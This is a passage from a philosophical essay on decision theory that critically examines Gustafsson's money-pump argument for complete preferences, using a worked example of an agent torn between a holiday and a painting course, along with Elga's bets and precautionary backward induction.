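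A defender of gaps can therefore ask why ending up with A⁻ is irrational in the travel agent's tree if it needn't be in the dual tree. The best answer is probably that Kay could have secured A with a single choice at node 1 of the travel agent's tree. In the dual tree, getting A also depends on a later choice between A and B⁻, which her preferences don't settle. The difference is real, but it makes the premise look more like a judgment about one kind of tree than a general truth about soured outcomes.

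### Irrational sequences without an irrational choice

Rational Decomposition rules out the idea that Kay's choices were each fine and only their combination was irrational. It still allows a bad sequence to contain no bad choice, because the fault may lie in the agent's credences or preferences, as Gustafsson thinks it does when the coffee drinker pays in the Upfront Money Pump.

Gustafsson defends the principle on the ground that people can choose only at particular moments. Suppose Kay violates no requirement of rationality at node 1 or at node 2. A ban on the whole sequence would then never require her to choose differently at any moment. If the ban does forbid her to take A⁻ at node 2, where she can still avoid completing the sequence, then taking A⁻ is an irrational choice, as Rational Decomposition predicts. Gustafsson accepts that there may be requirements on how a person's choices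 fit together over time, but he denies that anyone could violate one without violating some requirement at a particular moment.

Rabinowicz's *Value Relations Revisited* (2012), which analyses relations such as "better" and "equally good" in terms of fitting attitudes, offers a counterexample. The agent is undecided between two complete rankings, which match Kay's as a parent (A, A⁻, B, from best to worst) and as a painter (B, A, A⁻).

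At node 1 the agent may give up A for B, because B is better on the painter's ranking. At node 2 the agent may give up B for A⁻, because A⁻ is better on the parent's ranking. But the sequence replaces A with A⁻, which is worse on both rankings. According to Rabinowicz, the sequence is irrational even though neither choice in it is irrational.

Gustafsson replies that the example relies on myopic choice. At node 1 the agent compares A with B as if accepting the trade settled the matter, when it leads to another decision. In correspondence, Rabinowicz suggested repairing the example by supposing that the agent is highly confident of keeping B at node 2 but turns out to be wrong. Then even an agent who looks ahead has a reason, on the painter's ranking, to accept the first trade.

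Gustafsson's only reply to this version is his original argument, that a ban on the sequence would never guide the agent away from completing it. This is a weak answer to the example itself, because it doesn't identify when the agent went wrong, and a false prediction needn't be irrational. The argument also assumes that rationality has to guide people as they choose. Someone who thinks we can also judge a stretch of a person's life as a whole, after the fact, can accept the repaired example and say that the agent made no irrational choice but was still irrational over time.

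Other well-known cases give less support to this position. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a person takes money for each of a long series of imperceptible increases in pain and ends up in agony. The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle, and Gustafsson thinks the Upfront Money Pump has already shown such preferences to be irrational, even if no single step seems irrational.

### Elga's two bets

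The same question comes up for people with imprecise credences, who have a range of probabilities for a claim instead of a single number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people don't have them. Suppose Sally cares only about money, and her credence that it will rain tomorrow spans 10 to 80 percent. She knows she will be offered two bets, one immediately after the other. These are Elga's Bet A and Bet B, renamed here the dry bet and the rain bet to avoid confusion with the holiday and the course.

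| What Sally accepts | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry bet only | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Rain bet only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Elga's main premise is that it is irrational to reject both bets, since accepting both guarantees five dollars. Someone with a precise credence never has to reject both. The dry bet has a positive expected value if the chance of rain is below 60 percent, and the rain bet does if the chance is above 40 percent, so at least one bet is always attractive. But Sally's credence covers values on both sides of each cut-off, so it seems that she may reject the dry bet and then reject the rain bet too.

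One could require Sally to bet as if her credence were 45 percent, the midpoint of her range. Elga points out that this would undermine the reason for having imprecise credences. If her evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it should also be too thin to support an exact price for every bet.

Another proposal, which Elga calls Sequence, is to reject Rational Decomposition. Sally may reject either bet, but the sequence of rejecting both is irrational. Elga compares two situations in which Sally considers the rain bet. In one she has just rejected the dry bet, and in the other she was never offered it. Accepting the rain bet has the same consequences in both situations, and so does rejecting it. Since she cares only about money, rationality should require the same of her in both. Sequence, however, implies that she has to accept the rain bet to remain perfectly rational in the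 first situation but not in the second.

A defender of Sequence can answer that the verdict on rejecting the rain bet is the same in both situations, and that only the verdict on Sally's whole history differs. Elga would say that Sally still has to act differently to stay rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree in much the same way.

One can also accept that Sally may reject both bets. Isaac Levi's theory of imprecise probabilities allows this, and he accepted it. Elga finds it implausible but says he has no further argument against it. The blog post *Combining Bets* (2008) uses bets with the same payoffs to make a more limited point. If Sally is offered both bets at the same time, it would be crazy to turn both down, even though she could reasonably turn down either one on its own. So even if it is permissible to reject each of two bets, it may not be permissible to reject the pair.

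This is true, but it doesn't threaten Rational Decomposition. When the offers come together, Sally makes one choice among four packages, and choosing the empty package is irrational. Gustafsson sets aside a similar class of counterexamples because they involve a single choice rather than a series, whereas Elga's bets come one after the other.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defends imprecise credences and disputes Elga's case for the principle of sequential choice that the argument relies on. Gustafsson's derivation suggests another way to resist Elga's conclusion. Suppose Elga is right that rejecting both bets is irrational. If Sally's credences are rational, Rational Decomposition implies that at least one of the rejections is irrational. Decision-Tree Separability implies that rejecting the rain bet is not irrational, since she could rationally reject it if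 it were her only offer. So rejecting the dry bet is irrational.

Precautionary backward induction gives the same result. If Sally rejects the dry bet, she may end up with nothing, which is worse than the sure five dollars she could get by accepting both bets. If she accepts it, she will end up with either the dry bet alone or both bets, and neither is worse for her than the rain bet alone or nothing. So precaution requires her to accept the dry bet. After that, she may accept or reject the rain bet. If the rain bet came first, she would have to accept that one.

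Elga doesn't consider this rule, and it passes his test. It treats the rain bet as optional for Sally whether or not she has already rejected the dry bet. A person with imprecise credences can therefore accept his main premise without accepting his conclusion. This counts in favour of precaution, and it suggests that Elga's bets are no stronger an objection to imprecise credences than the travel agent's scheme is to preferential gaps.

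### If Kay keeps the course

Step 7 is the most surprising part of the derivation. If giving up the holiday is irrational when Kay goes on to pay for it again, Future-Choice Independence implies that it is also irrational when she keeps the course and loses nothing.

Gustafsson used to disagree. In a 2016 paper, he argued that the money pump for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete. He also suggested there that choosing A⁻ at node 2 makes the earlier choice irrational without being irrational itself. On this view, it was permissible for Kay to give up the holiday if she then keeps the course. Ralf Bader made much the same suggestion in a 2019 paper on the ethics of doing less good than one could.

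This view makes the rationality of Kay's choice at node 1 depend on something that hasn't happened yet, though it has the attraction of criticising her only when she actually loses a dollar. Imagine two people who have the same preferences, beliefs and evidence at node 1, and who both give up the holiday for the same reasons. One later keeps the course and the other pays to change back. On this view, the first person chose rationally at node 1 and the second did not, although nothing about them differed at the time. Neither could have used this verdict to decide what to do without already knowing what they would do next.

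Gustafsson now thinks that the rationality of a choice can depend only on the state of the world when the person makes it, and possibly at earlier times. So it can still depend on what the person predicts. Backward induction needs only predictions, so it doesn't conflict with Future-Choice Independence.

The new view has a drawback too, because it implies that giving someone an option she doesn't have to use can make one of her other options irrational. Suppose Kay can't rank a blue coat and a green one. If all sales are final, she may rationally buy either. Now suppose the shop lets anyone who buys the green coat exchange it for the blue one for a one-dollar fee. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution covers decision trees of this kind, with the blue coat as X and the green one as Y, and it implies that buying the green coat is now irrational, even if she keeps it.

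This is an odd effect for a returns policy to have, but it is not a serious loss for Kay. She doesn't prefer the green coat to the blue one, and she can buy the blue one without risking a fee.

Someone who finds the result unacceptable can reverse the argument. Future-Choice Independence implies only that whether it is rational to buy the green coat doesn't depend on what Kay does afterwards. If it is clearly fine to buy the green coat and keep it, then it is also fine to buy it and later pay to exchange it. Given Decision-Tree Separability, paying for the exchange is fine as well. They would then have to say either that the sequence was not irrational or that it was irrational without containing an irrational choice, which Rabinowicz thinks is possible.

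So Gustafsson's four premises conflict with the judgment that Kay may buy the green coat and keep it, but the derivation doesn't show which of the five claims to give up. The judgment may get much of its appeal from the case where all sales are final and Kay has no later choice, which would favour Gustafsson. But his weakest premise is probably Rational Decomposition, because the repaired version of Rabinowicz's example describes a believable way to violate it.

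### A possible loss with no possible gain

The derivation covers only one kind of tree. Gustafsson gives another argument for precautionary backward induction in general, though he describes this argument as slightly less conclusive. If Kay gives up the holiday, she may end up with something worse than A and can't end up with anything she prefers to A. The trade has a potential downside and no potential upside, so accepting it is irrational.

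This argument would be hard to resist if the course were exactly as good as the holiday for Kay, but there is a gap between them. The table shows how the gap matters by comparing the scores she might get from the trade with the 10 and 2 she gets by keeping the holiday.

| Result of accepting the trade | Change as a parent | Change as a painter |
|---|---|---|
| Soured holiday (A⁻) | −1 | −1 |
| Course (B) | −8 | +8 |
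| Something exactly tied with A on both scores | 0 | 0 |

Kay would have nothing to gain by accepting if B were the option in the last row, but with the actual course she might gain eight points as a painter. The claim that there is no upside is true only in the sense that she doesn't prefer the course to the holiday overall.

When preferences are complete, this is enough, because an option that isn't better than A is either worse than A or equally good. When there is a preferential gap, this doesn't follow, so the dominance rule doesn't forbid the trade.

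The same problem affects possible losses. Precaution requires Kay to give up the holiday for a free choice between the course and the same holiday with a dollar refunded, even though she might end up with the course, which is eight points worse for her as a parent. In both trees the rule's verdict depends on a single dollar and not at all on the course, although the course differs from the holiday by far more than a dollar on each score.

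One might defend this by saying that Kay has no view about how the painter's gain compares with the parent's loss, so the course can't count for or against the trade. Both sides of her agree only about the dollar. But that means they agree that A is better than A⁻, not that she should refuse the trade. As a parent, Kay should refuse it whatever she would do later. As a painter, she risks one point for a possible gain of eight, and might well think the risk worth taking.

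The argument from "no possible gain" is therefore weakest in the cases that matter here, where the agent has a gap in their preferences. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution doesn't depend on that argument. None of its conditions compares X with Y, and its derivation never assumes that swapping the holiday for the course brings no gain. Someone who doubts the general rule still has to reject one of the four premises to avoid the minimal requirement, and Gustafsson's money pump against incomplete preferences needs only that requirement.

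## The Precaution Money Pump, choice by choice

If Kay follows precaution, she keeps the holiday she has booked, and the travel agent's first scheme earns him nothing. But if he knows that she chooses this way, he can design a different series of offers.

### The Dual-Souring Money Pump

He might try a tree in which precaution leaves Kay free to choose. Suppose he has two counters, and she has to pick one before she picks a trip. At the first, he charges an extra dollar for the holiday, so she can leave with A⁻ or B. At the second, he charges the extra dollar for the course, so she can leave with A or B⁻. This is the Dual-Souring Money Pump, for which Gustafsson cites Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988). That paper is a reply to Teddy Seidenfeld, who had argued for giving up a complete ranking rather than other axioms of expected utility theory.

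None of the three rules forbids either counter, because each may lead to a worse outcome than the other and Kay has a preferential gap between the two soured trips. So she may go to either counter and then pay a dollar for a trip she could have had for free at the other.

However, she may also leave without paying the dollar, or with a different trip from the one she booked. Suppose four customers like Kay have booked the holiday, and each leaves with a different one of the four results. If the course is worth $20 more to the travel agent than the holiday, he gains $1 on A⁻, breaks even on A, and loses $20 on B and $19 on B⁻, for a total loss of $38. This is why Gustafsson doesn't consider the tree a plausible exploitation scheme.

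### Four offers

To make money reliably, the travel agent needs a series of offers in which paying him is Kay's only rational choice. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump is such a series. Kay starts with the holiday, A, and knows all four offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the series.

| Node | What the travel agent offers | If Kay accepts | If Kay refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to leave her alone for $1 | ends with A⁻ | on to node 2 |
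| 2 | to leave her alone for $2 | ends with A⁻⁻ | on to node 3 |
| 3 | the course in exchange for the holiday | ends with B | on to node 4 |
| 4 | the course in exchange for the holiday and $1 | ends with B⁻ | ends with A |

In the two-score model, A is (10, 2), A⁻ is (9, 1) and A⁻⁻ is (8, 0), while B is (2, 10) and B⁻ is (1, 9).

Kay works backward from node 4, where she would choose between B⁻ and A. A is higher on the first score and B⁻ is higher on the second, so she has a preferential gap between them and might choose either.

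At node 3 she can take B or move on to that choice. Moving on may leave her with B⁻, which is worse than B, or with A, which she doesn't prefer to B. Precaution therefore forbids moving on, so she would take B.

At node 2 she can predict this, so she is choosing between A⁻⁻ and B. She has a preferential gap between them, so again she might choose either.

At node 1, she can pay a dollar and end up with A⁻. If she refuses, she may end up with A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, or with B, which she doesn't prefer to A⁻. Refusing would violate Precaution, so she pays.

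Kay already had the holiday and could have kept it for free by refusing all four offers. Unlike the travel agent's first scheme, this pump is forcing. He can reason the same way Kay does, so he knows before he starts that she will pay at once and that he won't have to hand over the course.

The argument doesn't depend on Kay's particular scores. Gustafsson starts with any gap between A and B and applies Strong Insensitivity to Souring, his principle that a gap survives some souring of either option, three times. He uses it to sour A, to sour B, and then to sour A⁻, which also has a gap with B. This gives him all the preferences the tree needs:

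A ≻ A⁻ ≻ A⁻⁻ ∥ B ≻ B⁻ ∥ A, with B ∥ A and B ∥ A⁻.

### The effect of the third offer

The coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump could keep the original cup only by turning down one they preferred to it, but Kay prefers none of the four offers to the holiday. If she reached node 4, she could rationally keep the holiday there. She won't reach it, because precaution leads her to take the course at node 3 in case she later pays a dollar extra for it.

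To see how much depends on node 3, suppose the travel agent leaves out the third offer. If Kay refuses to pay him two dollars, she chooses directly between B⁻ and A. At node 2 she compares A⁻⁻ with those two outcomes. A is better than A⁻⁻, and B⁻ isn't worse, so precaution forbids her to pay the two dollars. At node 1 she compares A⁻ with the same two outcomes, and precaution forbids her to pay one dollar for the same reason. She refuses both demands and ends up with A or B⁻.

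So precaution forbids Kay to pay unless there is an offer of a free exchange, in which case it requires her to pay. This is a strange effect, since the free exchange is the only one of the four offers that involves no payment.

The third offer changes what Kay can expect if she refuses to pay. Without that offer, she might keep A, so paying for A has a possible cost and no possible benefit. With the offer, she can predict that she would take B at node 3, so A is no longer a rationally allowed outcome of refusing. The remaining outcomes are A⁻⁻ and B. Node 1 now has the same structure as the travel agent's first scheme, except that each version of A is a dollar worse. Precaution required her to keep A rather than risk A⁻ in that scheme, so it now requires her to take A⁻ rather than risk A⁻⁻.

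Gustafsson points out that the narrower requirement, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, has the same implications. It applies directly at node 3, where Kay can have B or move on to a choice between soured B and A, and she doesn't prefer A to soured B. It applies less directly at node 1, because it covers trees in which moving on leads to a choice between two prospects, and refusing at node 1 leads to a choice between A⁻⁻ and more offers. Gustafsson therefore combines the requirement with standard backward induction, so that Kay can treat node 3 as if it were B.

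The reasoning behind the requirement for two-node trees seems to carry over to this extension, though someone could accept the requirement and question the extension. If Kay refused to pay one dollar and then paid two, she would have a soured version of something she could have secured with a single choice. Gustafsson's derivation treats that kind of sequence as irrational.

### The preventative and dominance rules

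Gustafsson discusses this tree only for agents who follow precaution. The last two columns of the table come from applying the definitions of the other rules to Kay's preferences.

| Node | Precautionary | Preventative | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B⁻ or A | B⁻ or A | B⁻ or A |
| 3 | B | B | B or refuse |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ or refuse | A⁻⁻ or refuse | A⁻⁻ or refuse |
| 1 | A⁻ | A⁻ | A⁻ or refuse |
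| What Kay may end up with | A⁻ | A⁻ | any of the five prospects |

The preventative rule requires the same choices as precaution. At node 3, refusing may lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, the only outcome of accepting. At node 1, refusing may lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, the only outcome of accepting. So Kay has to accept at both nodes.

She would pay under the preventative rule even if the travel agent left out the third offer. At node 2 of that shorter tree, the rule would let her pay two dollars, since A⁻⁻ isn't worse than B⁻. It would forbid her to refuse at node 1, because she might later accept A⁻⁻. The chance of keeping A wouldn't change this, since possible gains don't count under the rule. The preventative rule is therefore easier to exploit than precaution, even though it blocks the travel agent's first scheme just as well.

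The dominance rule has the opposite effect. It forbids refusing B at node 3 only if Kay likes B at least as much as both A and B⁻, and she can't rank B against A. So she may refuse, and A remains a possible result. At nodes 1 and 2, each option has a possible outcome that she can't rank against a possible outcome of the other, so the rule forbids nothing there either. Kay may refuse everything and keep the holiday, but she may also pay one dollar, or refuse that and pay two.

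Under the dominance rule, Kay may still lose the dollar to the travel agent, but she isn't certain to. The tree is therefore a non-forcing pump for agents who use this rule.

The protection disappears if we replace Kay's gaps with indifference that persists after small losses. Suppose someone is indifferent between free trips to Austin (A) and Boston (B), and stays indifferent if either trip costs a dollar or two. At node 3, B is at least as preferred as A and better than B⁻, so the dominance rule requires this person to take B. At node 1, A⁻ is better than A⁻⁻ and at least as preferred as B, so the rule requires them to pay. The pump also works on this person under the other two rules.

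### A proof in three stages

When Kay pays at node 1, she relies on predictions about nodes she could reach only by making a mistake. In their proof for the Upfront Money Pump, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz needed only the weaker assumption that agents choose rationally, and trust themselves to do so, at nodes they can reach without choosing irrationally.

That proof was for BI-terminating problems, in which every choice that backward induction prescribes ends the series. The Precaution Money Pump isn't BI-terminating, because backward induction lets Kay refuse at node 2, and refusing takes her to another choice at node 3. Gustafsson shows that the weaker assumption is still enough by refuting three suppositions in turn.

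Suppose Kay can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without choosing irrationally. At node 4 she might then choose either B⁻ or A, and she would know this at node 3. By precaution, refusing B at node 3 is irrational. But she can reach node 4 only by refusing B, so the supposition is false. At least one of the refusals at nodes 1, 2 and 3 must therefore be irrational.

Now suppose she can reach nodes 2 and 3 without an irrational choice. Then the refusals at nodes 1 and 2 aren't irrational, so the refusal at node 3 must be irrational, and she would take B there. Node 2 is therefore a choice between A⁻⁻ and B, and she might choose either. By precaution, refusing A⁻ at node 1 is irrational. But she has to refuse it to reach node 2, which is another contradiction. So at least one of the refusals at nodes 1 and 2 is irrational.

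Finally, suppose Kay can reach node 2 without an irrational choice. Then refusing at node 1 isn't irrational, so refusing at node 2 must be, and she would pay two dollars there. So at node 1 she is choosing between losing one dollar and losing two. She prefers to lose one, so refusing at node 1 is irrational. This contradicts the supposition, so she has to pay at node 1.

She can't reply that paying is irrational as well, because on Gustafsson's definition refusing is irrational only if accepting is permitted.

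In the earlier reasoning, Kay could accept or refuse at node 2, and in the last stage of the proof she has to accept. These claims don't conflict, because the second follows only from the supposition that she can reach node 2 without an irrational choice, and the proof shows that this is false. So Gustafsson hasn't shown that Kay would pay two dollars if she found herself at node 2. She could get there only by a mistake, and the weaker assumption doesn't determine what she would do after one.

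It also doesn't help her to predict that she would wrongly refuse the course at node 3 and then keep A, for the same reason that predicting a mistake didn't help the coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump.

The last stage needs only a preference for losing less money, but the first two need precaution. Someone who accepts only the dominance rule can reject the proof at its first stage, because that rule doesn't make it irrational to refuse B.

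### Larger payments

The travel agent could charge more than one dollar. Kay's preferential gap between the holiday and the course remains even if either option is made seven dollars worse, and the agent can use this in a tree with the same four nodes.

| Node | Offer | Scores if Kay accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to leave her alone for $12 | (−2, −10) |
| 2 | to leave her alone for $13 | (−3, −11) |
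| 3 | the course in exchange for the holiday and $6 | (−4, 4) |
| 4 | the course in exchange for the holiday and $7 | (−5, 3) |

At node 4 she still has a gap between the course and the holiday, because 3 is more than the holiday's second score of 2. At node 3, precaution makes her take the course for $6 rather than risk paying $7. At node 2 she has a gap between (−3, −11) and (−4, 4). At node 1 she pays $12 rather than risk paying $13. She would prefer the course at no extra cost to the holiday at even $8 extra, yet here she pays $12 to keep a holiday she already had.

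Gustafsson sketches a ruinous version that repeats the pump many times, with payments that gradually get smaller. At the start, the agent can pay a large sum to end the whole series.

The travel agent can add four offers before the four in the table. He first asks Kay for $24 and then $25 to leave her alone. He then offers her the course in exchange for the holiday plus $18, and then for the holiday plus $19. She can predict that if she refuses all four offers she will pay $12. There is a gap between that outcome and the course for $19 extra, so she would accept the course for $18 extra rather than risk paying $19. In the same way, she would pay $24 at the start rather than risk paying $25. Each further set of four offers adds $12, so with 84 sets he could get $1,008 from her at the first node. The proof from the weaker assumption extends to this longer series, because each new pair of offers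 only requires repeating the proof's last two stages.

This assumes that the gap remains when both trips cost hundreds of dollars more. It does for Kay, because each dollar always subtracts 1 from both of her scores, but a person with a limited budget might stop caring about either trip long before that. However, the argument requires only a single dollar.

### The premises

Gustafsson lists ten premises for the money-pump argument that rational preferences are complete. The right-hand column gives each premise's role in Kay's case.

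| Premise | What it does in the argument |
|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | ensures that Kay's gap survives a small loss on at least one side |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | ensures that it survives a small loss on the other side too |
| Decision-Tree Separability | lets her choose either option at node 4, whatever she turned down earlier |
| Backward induction at nodes that she can reach without irrational choices | lets her use predictions about later nodes when she decides at earlier ones |
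| The Irrationality of Single Sourings | helps to establish Minimal Unidimensional Precaution |
| The Principle of Rational Decomposition | helps to establish Minimal Unidimensional Precaution |
| The Principle of Future-Choice Independence | helps to establish Minimal Unidimensional Precaution |
| The possibility of the Precaution Money Pump | ensures that someone with Kay's preferences could face these four offers |
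| The Principle of Unexploitability | makes it irrational to pay for A when she could have kept it |
| The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | turns the conflict in this one tree into a fault in her preferences everywhere |

Anyone who already accepts Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, or the precautionary rule itself, can drop the three premises that Gustafsson uses only to derive it. That leaves precaution and seven other premises, including Decision-Tree Separability. Separability is still needed because the pump works only if Kay is free to take B⁻ at node 4 even though she turned down B at node 3.

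The argument would fail without the symmetry premise. Suppose Kay's gap remained when the holiday got slightly worse, but she preferred the holiday to the course as soon as the course cost any more. She would then keep A at node 4. At node 3, she would choose between B and A and might pick either. At node 2, refusing to pay could lead to A, which is better than A⁻⁻, and couldn't lead to anything worse than A⁻⁻. Precaution would therefore forbid her to pay there and, for the same reason, at node 1.

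A defender of gaps could reject this premise, but doing so would only help people whose gaps are lopsided. Kay's gaps aren't lopsided, and neither are those of most people who feel torn between two careers.

The possibility premise also requires every plan in the tree to be available, meaning that the agent can intentionally follow it, because Gustafsson makes this part of the description of every tree. So Kay must be able to set out at node 1 to refuse everything, even though precaution lets her predict that she would take the course at node 3. If she can't set out to do this, the Principle of Unexploitability doesn't apply to her payment. As with the coffee drinker, Gustafsson would blame her preferences for making the plan unavailable. But Kay prefers none of the offers to what she has, so a critic can say that precaution makes it unavailable.

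### What else depends on Completeness

The ten premises don't include Transitivity, Independence or Continuity, the axioms from which, together with Completeness, Gustafsson derives expected utility theory. He defends Completeness first because his arguments for the other three rely on it.

Transitivity requires that X ≿ Z whenever X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z. Independence concerns mixtures of prospects. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and is offered two tickets for a coin toss. One gives tea on heads, the other gives coffee on heads, and both give nothing on tails. The weak version of Independence forbids preferring the coffee ticket, while the strong version requires preferring the tea ticket. Continuity requires that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then they prefer some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefer Y to some other such lottery.

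| Requirement | Does Gustafsson's argument for it assume Completeness? |
|---|---|
| Acyclicity (no chain of strict preferences leads back to where it began) | no |
| Strong Acyclicity (the same for chains that also contain ties, if at least one preference is strict) | no |
| Transitivity | yes |
| Transitivity of strict preference | yes |
| Independence, weak version | no |
| Independence, strong version | yes |
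| Continuity | yes |

The argument for the weak version of Independence shows why some of these pumps don't need Completeness. Suppose the tea drinker holds a coffee ticket and violates that version by preferring it to the tea ticket. Before the toss, an exploiter offers to go away for a penny. If the drinker refuses and the coin lands heads, the exploiter will offer to exchange the coffee for tea, and the drinker will accept. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to having the tea ticket. The drinker prefers the coffee ticket even with a penny less, so they pay, although they could have kept it for free by refusing both offers. At each node they strictly prefer one predicted outcome to the other, so their preferences settle every choice and the argument needs neither precaution nor Completeness.

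The strong version is different because someone can violate it without reversing a preference. The drinker may prefer tea to coffee but have a preferential gap between the two tickets. They may then also have a gap between the soured coffee ticket and the tea ticket, in which case they need not pay the penny. Gustafsson rules out this person by appealing to Completeness.

If the drinker is instead indifferent between the tickets, Gustafsson uses Transitivity. He sours the tea so slightly that the drinker still prefers it to coffee. A ticket for the soured tea is worse than the original tea ticket, and the drinker is indifferent between the original tea ticket and the coffee ticket. By Transitivity, the drinker prefers the coffee ticket to the soured tea ticket, and the penny scheme works on that preference. But Gustafsson's argument for Transitivity also assumes Completeness. One reason is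 that a person may rank X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, but be unable to compare X with Z. This violates Transitivity, and Gustafsson excludes it only because it also violates Completeness.

If the Precaution Money Pump fails, Gustafsson therefore loses his defence of Transitivity, Continuity and the strong version of Independence, but he keeps his case against cycles and his argument against the preferences in the Allais Paradox, a well-known objection to Independence. In the paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Gustafsson's pump against this combination uses only strict preferences, so it would still work if rationality allowed gaps in preferences.

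People with gaps in their preferences may still satisfy an axiom even if the defence of it fails. Kay's preferences satisfy both Transitivity and the strong version of Independence. If X scores at least as high as Y on both of her measures, and Y scores at least as high as Z on both, then X scores at least as high as Z on both. And if X is better than Y, mixing each with the same chance of something else shrinks the difference in scores but never removes it.

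Even if Gustafsson's argument for Completeness succeeds, Kay doesn't need a ready-made opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson compares a rational person to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers when asked, without having every sum stored.

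## Probabilities for one's own later choices

In the Precaution Money Pump, Kay takes the course at node 3 because she might otherwise pay a dollar extra for it at node 4. The precautionary rule applies however unlikely this is, so she would have to take the course even if the chance were one in a million. Yet the later choice is her own, and at node 4 she can keep the holiday, which she doesn't like any less than the course.

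Gustafsson grants that whether a choice is rational may depend on how likely the agent thinks each of their later choices is. If Kay assigns probabilities to choosing each of her options at node 4, refusing the course at node 3 amounts to a lottery between A and B⁻. One can then object that she has no reason to take B unless she prefers it to that lottery.

Kay would prefer to take the course (B) if it were tied with the holiday (A). Someone who adds the two scores together gives A and B 12 each and B⁻ 10. For that person, a one-in-a-million chance of B⁻ lowers the value of refusing B to 11.999998, so taking B is slightly better. But Kay has a preferential gap between A and B rather than a tie, so the tiny risk doesn't settle her choice. At the same odds, refusing B gives her expected scores of almost exactly (10, 2), and she can't rank those against the course, just as she can't rank the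 holiday against it.

### Comparing lotteries on several scales

The objection relies on expected multi-utility, a way of comparing lotteries of which Kay's two scores are the simplest case. The agent has a set of utility functions and strictly prefers one lottery to another if and only if the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) prove in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* that if a person may be unable to rank some lotteries but satisfies the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, some set of utility functions represents their preferences in this way. The proof requires a technical condition on the set of prizes, which any finite set meets. So someone who gives up Completeness and keeps the other axioms should compare lotteries as Kay does. Gustafsson accepts those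 other axioms.

### How likely the bad choice has to be

Let p be the chance that Kay would keep the holiday at node 4, so that 1 − p is the chance that she would pay the extra dollar for the course.

| Choice at node 3 | Score as a parent | Score as a painter |
|---|---|---|
| Take B | 2 | 10 |
| Refuse | 1 + 9p | 9 − 7p |

Taking B is always better for her as a painter. As a parent, she does at least as well by taking it only if 1 + 9p ≤ 2, or p ≤ 1/9. So she prefers B only if she is at least 8/9 sure that she would pay the extra dollar. Otherwise she has a gap between taking B and refusing it.

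Now suppose she would take B at node 3, and let q be the chance that she would pay two dollars at node 2. Refusing to pay one dollar at node 1 then has an expected score of 2 + 6q for her as a parent and 10 − 10q as a painter, while paying gives her 9 and 1. As a parent, she does better by paying whatever q is. As a painter, she does at least as well by paying only if q is at least 9/10.

These thresholds come from Kay's scores, not from Gustafsson. Given them, his route through the tree requires Kay to be nearly certain that she would make two costly choices that her preferences leave open, which would be rather odd. Smaller payments make the thresholds stricter. If the course costs ten cents extra at node 4, she is required to take it at node 3 only if p is at most 1/81.

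Kay may have no idea how likely each choice is. Seidenfeld proposes that an agent treat an unsettled later choice as a chance event about which she is completely ignorant. This does not necessarily call for precaution. Suppose Kay considers every value of p possible and prefers B only if it is at least as good on both scores at every value. If p is 1, refusing simply gives her the holiday, so she still does not prefer B.

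So far, precaution has only restricted her choices where she has no preference. The general rule can also require her to take an option she likes less. Suppose she can have a short beach break with a painting class, which scores (5, 5). If she turns it down, she can choose between the holiday, the course and the same break for a dollar more, which scores (4, 4). She prefers none of these to the original break, and the more expensive break is worse, so precaution requires her to take the original. But suppose she thinks that, if she turned it down, she would have a 49 percent chance of taking the holiday, a 49 percent chance of taking the course and a 2 percent chance of taking the more expensive break. Turning down the original break then has expected scores of (5.96, 5.96), so she prefers to turn it down.

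This is a serious problem for the general rule, but not for Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. That requirement applies only if moving on leads to a choice between X⁻ and some Y that the agent doesn't prefer to X⁻. In Kay's model, Y then has the same scores as X⁻ or a lower score on at least one measure. Any lottery between X⁻ and Y is therefore worse than X on some measure, so she can't prefer it to X. The minimal requirement sometimes rules out choices her preferences allow, but following it never means acting against those preferences.

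### A payment without precaution

Suppose Kay thinks she would be equally likely to choose either option whenever she has a gap. In the Precaution Money Pump with its original payments, she then has a gap at every node and nothing forces her to pay. But the travel agent can drop the free exchange and change the amounts.

| Node | Offer | Scores if she accepts | Expected scores if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
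| 1 | to leave her alone for $1 | (9, 1) | (4.25, 0.25) |
| 2 | to leave her alone for $4 | (6, −2) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 3 | the course in exchange for the holiday and $7 | (−5, 3) | (10, 2) |

At node 3 she has a gap between the holiday and the expensive course. With even odds on her choice there, refusing at node 2 has expected scores of (2.5, 2.5). She has another gap at node 2, and with even odds on that choice too, refusing at node 1 has expected scores of (4.25, 0.25). Paying one dollar is better on both measures, so she pays, although she could have kept the holiday for free by refusing all three offers.

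Precaution would have protected her here. It forbids paying four dollars at node 2, because doing so is worse than keeping the holiday and is not better than the expensive course. It forbids paying one dollar at node 1 for the same reason.

So defenders of gaps can't just replace precaution with probabilities. By the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, one possible situation in which Kay's preferences force her to pay is enough to show that those preferences are irrational. It seems possible that she has made many such choices before and has gone each way about half the time. Her defenders can reply that her preferences alone don't force her to pay, because someone with the same preferences who expected to keep the holiday would refuse all three offers. But choosing each option half the time breaks no rule they have identified so far, so they need to explain why Kay may, or should,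 expect something else of herself.

### Three ways to foresee a tie

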